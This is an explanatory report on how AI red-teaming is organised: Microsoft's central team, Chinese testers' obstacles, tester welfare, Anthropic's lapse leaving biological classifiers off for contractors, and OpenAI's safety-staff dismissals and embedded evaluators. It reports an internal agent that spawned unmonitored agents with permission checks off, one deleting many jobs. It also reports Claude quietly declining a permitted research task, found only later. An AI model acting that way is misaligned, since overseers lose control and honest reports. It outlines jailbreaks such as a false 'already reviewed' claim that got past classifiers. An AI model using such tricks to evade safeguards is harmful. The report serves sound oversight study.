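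| People and AI | Specialists or non-specialists working with an AI system | When cost matters, or when people and AI find different harms |

Under this scheme, a payroll clerk who tries the coding tool is closer to the general public than to the experts, and a security engineer is an expert in only one of the relevant subjects. A company that assigns testing to a department still has to check which of these kinds of people the department lacks.

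Majumdar and colleagues would also include staff who don't work on the model. Policy experts can spot conflicts with regulation, and ethicists can question the values built into a product. Legal, risk and management staff can use the exercise to write rules and to discuss with engineers what might go wrong after launch. All these staff contribute most before development starts, when the team is deciding whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never do.

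Managers bring authority to testing, but they also have an interest in its outcome. A junior tester may hesitate to call a product unsafe in front of the manager who promised it to a customer. Having managers help choose the questions and fix the flaws is safer than letting them edit the findings.

### Microsoft's central team

Microsoft has had a dedicated AI red team since 2018. It describes the team as one of the first in the industry to cover both security and "responsible AI", which includes harms such as biased or dangerous answers. A single team therefore asks both the questions Givre wants security staff to ask and those he thinks developers ask by default.

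In January 2025 the team published a paper about its work. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* reports that the paper drew on 80 operations covering 100 products since 2021. Apps and features made up 45% of the products, models 24%, plugins 16% and copilots (Microsoft's AI assistants) 15%. About three-quarters of the products were therefore built around a model, and Majumdar and colleagues complain that other red teams examine such products too little.

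The team tries to imitate real attacks on a complete product instead of scoring a model on a benchmark. For each operation, it records the system under test, the kind of person the testers imitate, their methods, the weakness they exploit and the harm that could result. The person being imitated may be an ordinary user with no bad intentions, so the team can also record failures that no attacker caused.

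A central team builds up experience that a product team, which may launch only once a year, cannot match. But its capacity is limited. Microsoft's team has run eighty operations since 2021, roughly 20 a year, which is far too few to retest every product after every update. The team has also released PyRIT, a free toolkit that developers can use between visits from the specialists. It runs attacks over several turns of conversation and scores the results across repeated attempts.

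Microsoft calls red teaming the first step. Other programmes in the company then measure, manage and govern the risks. This lets the testers concentrate on finding problems, but a finding has to go through several handovers before anyone acts on it, and it could be lost along the way.

On 27 July 2026 Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA). According to Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, testing for many of the most serious failures requires knowledge of a subject, language or region that one team cannot fully supply. The company wrote that "external expertise is no longer supplemental to red teaming" and that in many cases it is essential.

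Through EXTRA, Microsoft gave money to 18 university laboratories on six continents and is building a network of specialists who can join its own tests. The gifts are unrestricted, so the laboratories don't owe Microsoft a particular result or product. The University of Washington received $25,000, according to *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026), and NYU received the same amount (NYU, 2026).

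An unrestricted gift leaves a laboratory about as independent as company money can, though a laboratory that hopes for another may still hesitate to embarrass the donor. The sums are also too small to pay for much testing. The specialist network could affect Microsoft's products more directly, but the company did not explain in the announcement who would set the scope of the specialists' work or whether they could publish their findings.

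Microsoft is also working with governments on how to test. *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) describes the company's plans to develop shared datasets and procedures with NIST, based partly on its red team's research. Shared procedures would make a security team's results easier to compare with a developer's.

### Seventeen interviews in China

Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people, whose accounts show what can happen to testers inside an organisation, whichever department they belong to. The researchers recruited people through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked them to suggest others. Five were internal red teamers, five were university researchers and three were engineers who also did testing. The others were two outsourced testers, a product manager and an outside expert on a government project. More than half had been testing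 for less than a year.

Ren and colleagues identified three obstacles, one of which they call "organisational resistance". Testing often started only after developers had built the software, and sometimes just before release, when a serious finding could upset the launch. An outsourced tester recalled that on the fifth day of a test, the boss hinted that they should let the defending blue team win. Another outsourced tester's team paused the sensors that fed an AI weather forecasting system. The defenders had no way to fix the flaw, and furious leaders ordered the attacks to stop.

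"Organisational inertia" means that testers find little because of how the organisation arranges their work. One cause is that testers are too close to the developers. In another case, a manager told testers to use their imaginations and avoid any attack already documented online, assuming the engineers would have fixed it, although a test should check whether they had.

The third obstacle is "organisational mediocracy", which means doing just enough to satisfy a regulator. The outside expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat them. A tester at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be "the second least" compliant in the industry, because being the safest would make the product worse for customers and being the least compliant would attract regulators.

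Seventeen interviews are enough to establish that these things happen and explain how, but not to show how common the obstacles are, even in China. The sample was not random, and people recruited through friends may have similar experiences. The sensitive-word lists also reflect Chinese content rules, so a company elsewhere might do the minimum in some other way. Nearly all the accounts come from testers. A manager might have had a good reason to stop an attack on working weather sensors, but the study did not include that manager's account.

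Ren and colleagues did not compare companies where security teams run the tests with companies where developers do, so their findings don't favour either arrangement. A boss who wants the defenders to win could put the same pressure on a security team.

### The status and welfare of testers

Several of the Chinese testers had little standing to resist. On one government project, six junior testers faced a blue team of 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. The tester at the shopping company said that managers had gradually moved the checking of AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they thought less likely to quit. She was one of two women in the study, and this part of the study rests largely on her account of one workplace.

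Most of the companies offered testers no formal psychological support. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that testing carries risks that content moderation does not, because testers play the abuser and help to produce the harmful material instead of only reviewing it. Earlier research found guilt, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts among testers, and those who were better at the job felt worse about themselves. Many testers are contractors without health benefits, and confidentiality agreements can make them wary of talking about the work.

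Mistreating a machine can be stressful. Pendse and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual learner they knew was not real. They showed physical signs of stress even when the learner communicated only by text, though less than when they could see and hear her. But brief stress in a laboratory is not lasting harm, and testers in an early Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks. Gillespie and colleagues also note that there is little research on the psychological effects of this work. There is enough evidence of harm to some testers to justify precautions, but nobody knows how many are affected.

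Pendse and colleagues borrow precautions from other professions:

- Actors step out of a role and talk it over afterwards, and testers could do the same, with separate usernames and chat applications for the work.
- Social workers take a mix of cases to avoid exhaustion, so managers could vary testers' assignments.
- Conflict photographers treat disturbing images like radiation and limit the dose.

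The researchers propose these measures by analogy and have not tried them on AI testers. But most are cheap, and a company can let testers take breaks without waiting for trial evidence that breaks help.

The radiation comparison is also relevant to who should test. Inviting the whole workforce spreads the exposure thinly, but it may reach people, such as sales staff, who did not expect to see such material in their jobs. A central team concentrates the exposure in a few people, whom the company can prepare and support. Salesforce offers free counselling to employees who see harmful content, which is sensible under either arrangement.

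Support helps little if people feel unable to accept it. Gillespie and colleagues warn that staff may be unable to refuse a request to test, and that unused counselling doesn't prove that nobody needed it. Testers should be able to turn down a subject without giving a reason, and managers should not count it against them.

### Who sets the scope and who can delay a release

Letting more staff run tests changes little if the scope of the tests stays narrow. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 practitioners who create or evaluate collections of test prompts. Their professional backgrounds influenced whether they treated testing as open exploration or as sorting answers into categories. The harms they chose to test for also determined which failures a test could reveal and which safeguards developers then built.

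In an extreme example from the Chinese study, four testers at a social media company checked an AI that wrote comments under users' posts. Each worked from a different part of a list of keywords, and they discussed only the words on it. They could run tests but had almost no say over scope, and moving them to the security department would not have changed that. A better rule would let any tester add a subject to the list and require someone outside the product team to approve any removal.

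Deciding who should have the power to delay a release is harder. If testers had a veto, nobody could tell them to let the defenders win. But testers see a product's flaws more clearly than its benefits, and a team that has to prove its worth by finding problems will keep finding them. Majumdar and colleagues accept that an organisation does not have to fix every risk testers find, provided it ranks and tracks the findings and checks that the repairs work.

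A compromise would let testers pause a release until a named executive outside the product team decides in writing whether to go ahead. The executive could still make a bad decision, but could not later claim not to have known about the problem. Feffer and colleagues recommend agreeing beforehand on what result would stop a launch, which would leave less to argue about. At the company that made the virtual try-on app, a running joke was that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. When early test results fell short of the standard for release on Apple's App Store, neither side could lower the standard to settle the argument.

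## Who may use a model with its safeguards off: Anthropic's contractors

An organisation has to decide which version of a model to give its testers. Checking whether a shop's chatbot is rude requires only the version that customers use, but measuring whether a model could help to make a biological weapon may require one that doesn't refuse. During such a test, the tester has access to the help that the safeguards are supposed to withhold. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had mistakenly left one of its main safeguards against biological weapons switched off for about 50,000 outside contractors.

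### What an unprotected model is for

Developers usually protect a model in layers. They train it to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers (separate programs that read each conversation as it happens and block dangerous questions or answers), and search stored conversations for misuse the classifiers missed. A helpful-only model is a reduced-safeguard model without the training to refuse, so it tries to answer whatever the user asks.

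When a model refuses to explain a laboratory procedure, a tester cannot tell whether it is able to. Somebody who later finds a jailbreak or steals the model will benefit from whatever ability it has. Developers therefore measure ability without refusals.

Testers also need to be able to switch off individual layers so that they can test each one alone. Suppose that training stops 90% of attacks and a classifier stops 90% of the rest. Someone testing the finished product sees 99% of attacks fail. They would see the same result if the classifier stopped 99% and training stopped nothing, but then one new trick against the classifier would leave the product defenceless.

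Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company did this with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic gave them model versions ranging from "completely unprotected" to fully safeguarded, so testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. The testers also received details of how the safeguards worked and a list of known weaknesses. They were shown the classifiers' scores as they typed, so they could see how close an attack had come to succeeding.

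The government testers found that early classifiers would let a conversation through if it contained a false claim that a human had already reviewed it. Anthropic fixed that. Another attack disguised harmful conversations so effectively that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching the flaw. Anthropic credits the testers' deep access for findings like these. It had no comparison group with less access, but a tester who can see the scores would probably learn faster than one who sees only "blocked".

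Helpful-only answers can also be used to judge how detailed jailbroken answers are. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which contestants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons past an early set of classifiers. Of the 339 people who succeeded with the first question, four succeeded with all eight. Graders scored the answers by counting details that a helpful-only model tended to give. Across the eight questions, jailbroken answers that passed averaged about 4.8 points, and helpful-only answers averaged about 7.0.

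The gap suggests that even a successful jailbreak gives an attacker a worse answer than the helpful-only model would. Anthropic calls the helpful-only scores "consistently much higher", but this is slightly too strong, because the jailbroken answers scored better on one question. Contestants also moved on as soon as an answer passed, so some could probably have got more from the model. Still, without the helpful-only answers for comparison, Anthropic could have counted the jailbreaks but not known how useful each was to an attacker.

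### How contractors got an internal exemption

Anthropic first released models with these biological classifiers in May 2025. In its safeguards report that month, it said some users with a legitimate business need could work without the classifiers. The company vetted these users by hand, checking whether each organisation was genuine, whether it complied with Anthropic's policies and how well it protected information. Anthropic judged that an attacker was unlikely to exploit these exemptions.

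Anthropic was already exempting a far larger group without knowing it. AI developers pay people to talk to their models and judge the answers, then use those judgements in training. Anthropic used outside vendors for this work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, disclosed that the classifiers had not run on any of the traffic through these human feedback platforms until April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people had this access and produced around 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,660 each.

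The cause was a flag, a setting attached to the traffic, that Anthropic meant only for internal use. On the contractors' traffic, it stopped the classifiers from blocking anything and switched off their logging, so traffic they would have flagged "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". The raw transcripts survived, but no alert prompted anyone to read them. Staff who rely on alerts cannot tell a classifier disabled in this way from one that has found nothing to block.

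Testers may need blocking turned off, but they rarely need logging turned off too. The two can be separated, since Anthropic showed government testers the classifiers' scores. If the classifiers had kept scoring the contractors' conversations without blocking them, Anthropic would have had a record of the worst requests from the first day, and somebody would probably have asked why none of them had been stopped.

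The contractors did not necessarily have helpful-only models. Switching off a classifier does not remove a model's training to refuse, so the models would still have refused many harmful requests made without a jailbreak. But someone with a jailbreak that overcame this training would have faced no second safeguard.

Anthropic left the vetting of these contractors to the vendors. Many vendors, it wrote, "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", meaning the less sophisticated of the would-be weapon makers it plans for. The vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating a fixed set of answers. According to The Next Web, Anthropic added in a footnote that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for instance as a red teamer. Red teamers are paid to ask for forbidden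 material, so a supervisor would have had little reason to find the threat actor's questions odd.

Some contractors abused their position, though apparently not to make weapons. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few people at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model directly. They used it for models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors got no model weights or customer data. The episode shows that some vendor staff would look for ways round their limits, and that Anthropic depended on an outsider to find out.

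### What the transcript review could find

Anthropic later had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the users had typed during the eleven months and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. The remaining 62 came from neither.

Staff read all 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk.

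The conclusion is probably right, because few people want to make such weapons and fewer would think of applying for a data-labelling job. But the review was weakest where Anthropic thought an attacker was most likely to be, among the red teamers. Staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. If five of the 378 had come from a real attacker, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two times in three. Reading the other 348 would have been a modest job for a company of Anthropic's size.

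Anthropic was also reassured that most of the conversations were short, because it expects an amateur to need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a weapon. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts this, because somebody stuck on one step might need only one good answer. Anthropic admitted in its 2025 safeguards report that it could not be confident about how likely that was. Contractors also averaged more than 2,000 exchanges each, so one could have asked for help in small pieces across many short conversations over several months.

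That possibility matters because Sonnet 5, if it judged each transcript separately, could have passed a series of questions that looked innocent one at a time. Anthropic makes the same point when it argues for storing users' data for 30 days on its most capable models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from the security blog ai.rud.is, the company wants to look across many requests because the steps towards a biological weapon may not look harmful in isolation. Searching each contractor's conversations together would have been a better test than searching them one at a time.

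The discovery led Anthropic to correct the safety assessment in its first *Risk Report* (2026). The report was published in February, while the gap was still open, and did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed at that time from very low to low. It also sees an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". thezvi thinks this is the right thing to worry about, and adds that such mistakes at Anthropic often last a long time and affect a great many people before anyone notices.

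The classifiers have applied to the contractors' traffic since April 2026, and Anthropic has closed the route to the stolen key. Neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is describes any change in how the vendors screen people. If the screening is still as weak as it was, Anthropic now depends on the classifiers for protection it once assumed vetting would provide.

### How tightly to restrict access

Anthropic could treat a model with its safeguards off as laboratories treat dangerous samples, by keeping a list of who may use it and a record of when they did. Several controls could help, but each would slow honest testers.

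| Control | What it could have done about the contractors | What it costs testers |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting by the developer | Made it harder for an attacker to get in through a vendor | Delay, and exclusion of people with unusual careers |
| Named users | Limited the exemption to those who needed it | A new approval whenever somebody joins the test |
| Time limits | Ended the exemption unless someone renewed it | Interruptions to long projects |
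| Logging that stays on | Left a record of dangerous requests | Less privacy, and less independence for outside testers |
| A second approver | Given someone a chance to ask why outsiders had an internal setting | Waiting, possibly for somebody who wants the test to fail |

Time limits seem to give the most protection for the effort involved, since renewing an exemption is little trouble for an honest evaluator. An exemption that expired every month would have needed about ten renewals before April 2026, and each time someone would have had to explain why people rating chatbot answers needed biological filters off.

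A second approver also need not slow testing much if approval covers a whole project instead of each prompt. ai.rud.is lists two-party approval among Anthropic's controls on access to model weights, so the company already accepts the principle for weights. A helpful-only model with good biological knowledge is dangerous enough to justify a second approver too. Weights still deserve the strictest rule, because a thief who copies them can remove the safeguards permanently, while Anthropic can cut off a contractor at any time.

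People who do the testing have reasons to resist having to ask permission to use a more compliant model. Safeguards already obstruct safety research, sometimes without anyone realising. The August report, as thezvi recounts it, describes an experiment in which Anthropic wanted Claude to invent new kinds of training data that would make a model misbehave, so that researchers could study the effect. Claude was willing to improve existing methods but not to invent new ones. The researchers learned this three days later, when they read its notebook by hand. If a researcher must then wait a week for permission, the delay grows from three days to ten.

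thezvi is less sympathetic, asking whether Anthropic really wants Claude to agree to such a request, given that the results could help someone sabotage a model. His own answer is that Claude should be free to refuse but should say openly that it is refusing. That seems right, and it would make a permission system work better too, because a researcher who hits an open refusal knows at once that the task needs another version of the model.

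Another objection to strict vetting is that it leaves too few points of view. Anthropic values its public bug bounties for the number and variety of reports they bring in. A short list of approved users would tend to favour people with security clearances and well-known employers, who may overlook what a nurse or a laboratory technician would notice. This is a strong reason to keep some testing open to outsiders, but a weaker reason to give them all an unprotected model, because most people who try to break safeguards need a model that has them. The 339 contestants in the chemical weapons challenge attacked a protected system, and only the grading required helpful-only answers.

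For the most difficult attacks, a small group may do better. thezvi reads the August report as showing that AISI was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods were. AISI's staff are government testers with unusual access, so it is hard to know whether skill or access made the difference. Either way, the result doesn't suggest that thousands of people with access to an unprotected model would find more.

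Outside testers have better reason to dispute logging than any other control. A company that reads an evaluator's prompts can learn the test in advance and prepare its model for it, and the European Code forbids storing the prompts without the evaluator's permission. The evaluator could instead keep the full log and hand it over only if there are signs of misuse. The developer could record the user's name and the time of each session, but not what they typed. Contractors whom the developer pays for feedback have no such claim to secrecy, since the developer is paying for their conversations.

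### When the danger comes from the top

Most of these controls assume that the person asking for access is junior to the person granting it, so a company's leaders can get round them. An executive who wanted to use an unfiltered model to plan a cyberattack, or to find ways of gaining political power, could ask a subordinate for approval, and the subordinate would find it hard to say no. The executive might also control who reads the logs.

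According to thezvi, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt safeguards that hold even when malicious insiders have a high level of access. But ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic's current security standard does not cover sophisticated insiders or state-backed attackers using new kinds of break-in. Anthropic says that no developer can yet stop attackers of that kind.

The company also plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for "concerning behavior by insiders", which includes both people and AI systems. This could reveal an employee who was misusing a helpful-only model. thezvi objects that Anthropic's planned measures would address theft and perhaps internal misuse, but not the concentration of power. His objection is persuasive about leaders, because a surveillance system whose findings go to executives gives them more power over everyone else.

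Restrictions can also protect managers from what their own testers might find. A manager who controls access to a model with its safeguards off can refuse it to the researcher most likely to find something embarrassing, and cite security as the reason. An outsider could not easily tell whether the refusal was prudent or self-serving. Testers in China faced much the same problem with a different tool when their bosses stopped an attack on a weather system.

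The best remedy for both dangers is an approver who does not depend on the person asking. For an ordinary engineer, this could be a security officer in another department. For an executive, it would have to be someone the executive can't dismiss, such as an independent board member. A tester who is refused access should be able to appeal to the same person. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports, could supervise such an arrangement. The Trust had not asked for a review when the August report came out, although that report would have been a good occasion for one because it corrected its predecessor and warned of further undiscovered gaps.

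### Safeguards that staff switch off by accident

Nobody at Anthropic decided to give 50,000 contractors an unfiltered model. A rule requiring approval might not have prevented it, because such a rule works only when somebody knows there is something to approve.

The August report contains a second example from inside the company, which ai.rud.is describes in detail. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was neither logging nor automatically monitoring that employee's use of AI. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents, also unmonitored, with their permission checks switched off. One of them deleted a large number of computing jobs, which is how Anthropic discovered the agents. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this without a record.

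The agents here were missing permission checks, which stop an agent from taking dangerous actions. The biological classifiers are a different kind of safeguard, meant to stop a model from giving a person dangerous information. In both cases an old or misplaced setting removed the safeguard and the means of noticing that it was gone. Anthropic says it now has controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping their checks, though its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of the sensitive clusters.

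After the cybersecurity tests of July 2026 in which its models reached real systems, Anthropic announced further measures on 31 August. It had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its leading models as agents and cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold model weights. It was also building controls to stop employees from "accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations" than those it had introduced for tests and training.

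These controls suit the problem well because they do not depend on an employee remembering a rule. If the protected version is the default, someone who needs an unprotected one has to ask for it, and the request creates the record that was missing in both cases. The controls will do less against an employee who switches off a safeguard on purpose. To catch that person, Anthropic has to rely on monitoring, which has its own limits. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system early in 2026 and found several new weaknesses, only some of which the company had fixed by August.

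The controls against accidental use apply to Anthropic's own employees, but the larger gap was on platforms used by other companies' staff. A simple check would cover both groups. Anthropic could regularly test every route to its models, including the vendors' platforms, with a harmless dummy request that the classifiers are set to block, and confirm that each attempt is refused and logged.

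## Who may share test findings with outsiders: the OpenAI dismissals

An employee allowed to run a model without its safeguards may still not be allowed to tell outsiders what it did. The results may contain a working jailbreak, give clues about how the company trains its models, or expose a flaw in another firm's software. They may also embarrass the company, which is a worse reason to keep them private but hard to distinguish from the others. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information. One of them had the job of talking to an outside evaluator.

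### Three dismissals and a letter

The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) cites the newspaper's report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

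On 8 October Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni published a four-page letter defending themselves, and each posted a short account online.

| | Work at OpenAI | Explanation of the dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in and was METR's technical contact | Says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR |
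| Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | Says OpenAI told her the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email |
| Balesni | Helped to investigate the break-in and worked on OpenAI's commitments to keep its models possible to monitor | Believes OpenAI put its near-term corporate interests ahead of safety |

Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said that OpenAI had given her access to the executive's email for recruiting, and that the IT department never removed it, although she had asked it to once she no longer needed the access. Her account would explain why she still had access, but it doesn't establish whether she used it after the recruiting ended.

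OpenAI responded on 9 October that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not publicly describe any violation, nor did it link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

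Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three and accused them of breaking its rules on information. They disagree about whether the three broke those rules and why OpenAI acted. Korbak's account and OpenAI's could both be true, because a message to METR could have broken a general policy on confidential information. The dismissal would then be both a policy matter, as OpenAI says, and a dismissal for talking to METR, as Korbak says. Outsiders can't decide between the two accounts without seeing the policy and the messages.

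Wang's account also makes a single motive harder to believe. Access to an executive's email has no obvious connection with METR, so OpenAI may have had separate complaints against three people, or it may have gone looking for a complaint against each of them. The public evidence fits either explanation.

### What the letter asked for

The three addressed the letter to several of OpenAI's oversight bodies, including its Safety and Security Committee, according to a TechCrunch report that Bot Mutiny cites. The letter was mainly about how advanced models are monitored and how OpenAI works with outside safety organisations.

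On monitoring, the three denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's latest Astra model to The Information, a news site that published an article on the subject on 1 September. On outside organisations, they denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also wrote that Balesni had taken care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them". If that is right, he at least tried to protect the company's secrets, though he and OpenAI may have disagreed about which details were sensitive.

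They asked OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its models closely, keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and remain a place where staff could disagree openly. They feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors "much more limited access and scope". They also thought such abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture" at OpenAI. Dent (2026) also reported this warning in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

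### Why companies keep secrets and evaluators need staff to talk

OpenAI has a legitimate interest in deciding which test findings are shared outside the company. An employee who shares a result may not know that another team is still repairing the flaw, or that the company has promised a partner to keep it confidential. Managers who fear leaks will also tell safety staff less, which makes internal testing worse. The company wrote that its work depends on "a high degree of trust", and any organisation that handles dangerous information could say the same.

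OpenAI may also have had good reasons for not explaining the dismissals publicly. A detailed account of a breach could repeat the secret or expose private information about an employee. But even if every dismissal was justified, staff who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe, and the cautious ones will avoid outside evaluators altogether.

Those evaluators need staff to talk to them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught problems such as the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on whether a company's monitors cover all its uses of a model and on how the company responds to an alarm, and an evaluator could test the model for months without learning much about either.

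Documents help investigators only if someone knows which ones to request. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". METR's inquiry at OpenAI that summer had answered seven agreed questions, and a worried employee could have told the investigators what else to ask.

METR's precautions weaken a company's possible objection that telling an evaluator a secret is only one step from publishing it. METR (2026) describes sorting information into six levels, from public to restricted even within METR. Staff refer to an unreleased model by a codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating it can read its answers. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions in mock conversations. They learn not to confirm even that they lack access to a model, because a few such denials would let a listener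 work out which models METR does have access to.

These precautions reduce the risk of a leak, though METR is describing its own practices, and a developer would bear most of the damage if they failed. They also limit what the public hears, because METR tells its staff not to comment on AI companies based on private information, except in official communications. An evaluator who knows that a reassuring public statement is wrong may therefore have to wait for a formal report to correct it.

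Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that an evaluator's verdict is not enough because the science of measuring whether AI systems might escape human control is young and has no settled methods, so experts can look at the same evidence and disagree. An accountant's signature is useful because other accountants know which checks it represents. AI evaluators have no such agreed checks yet, so the evidence behind their conclusions is unusually important, and any power to remove it is correspondingly serious.

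### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised in September to let outsiders work inside their companies. On 18 September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) described how embedded evaluators could follow a model through training and speak directly to staff. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

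The details came on 15 October, a week after the letter from OpenAI's former staff. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. Сизов (2026) sets out the terms in a Ukrainian report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (roughly, "Anthropic lets independent researchers look under the bonnet with staff-level access"). Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. The company compares the arrangement to banking regulators' practice of keeping examiners inside the largest banks.

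METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal the removed information. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

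These terms are much better than the ones METR had before. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. But that outcome depended on Anthropic's restraint, since the agreement did not guarantee it.

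METR published two more reviews on 5 November, which show how much a company can remove even without a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. Anthropic had the right to remove *any* non-public information from this assessment, not just the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier. The work may therefore have come under different terms.

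Anthropic's reason is respectable, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research could be dangerous, but withholding it also protects the company's commercial lead. METR reduced the damage by disclosing that Anthropic had used its right, and by listing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing from the argument and roughly where, though they still can't check it.

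Anthropic did not use its powers to hide disagreement. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They cover METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers; Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that investigates how models behave; and Goodfire, a company that examines models' internal workings. All four can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

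| Evaluator | Access | Scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, with an explanation of any limits on the work |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings, examined with its own software | Monitoring and correcting models during training | Lessons as the work proceeds, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
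| METR | Saved copies of a model from one training run, with records of its behaviour and of monitoring alerts | Misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then a planned test of its monitors | Independent, under the general terms |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests | Whether OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Its own report, with nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

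METR is to examine a run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success. The run is a sensible target because the same kind of training had made OpenAI's agents so persistent in July. METR can set its own priorities within that run.

OpenAI has therefore not ended its work with METR, although its former staff feared it would. Their fear that access would narrow is harder to dismiss. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable. OpenAI also approves which Transluce staff take part and decides whether they get anything beyond the agreed material. Transluce takes no payment and will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

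In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but thinks OpenAI has retreated from Altman's promise. He suggests that Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI. The description fits, since Goodfire's main task is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their training. That may be very useful, but the public should not expect it to serve as an audit.

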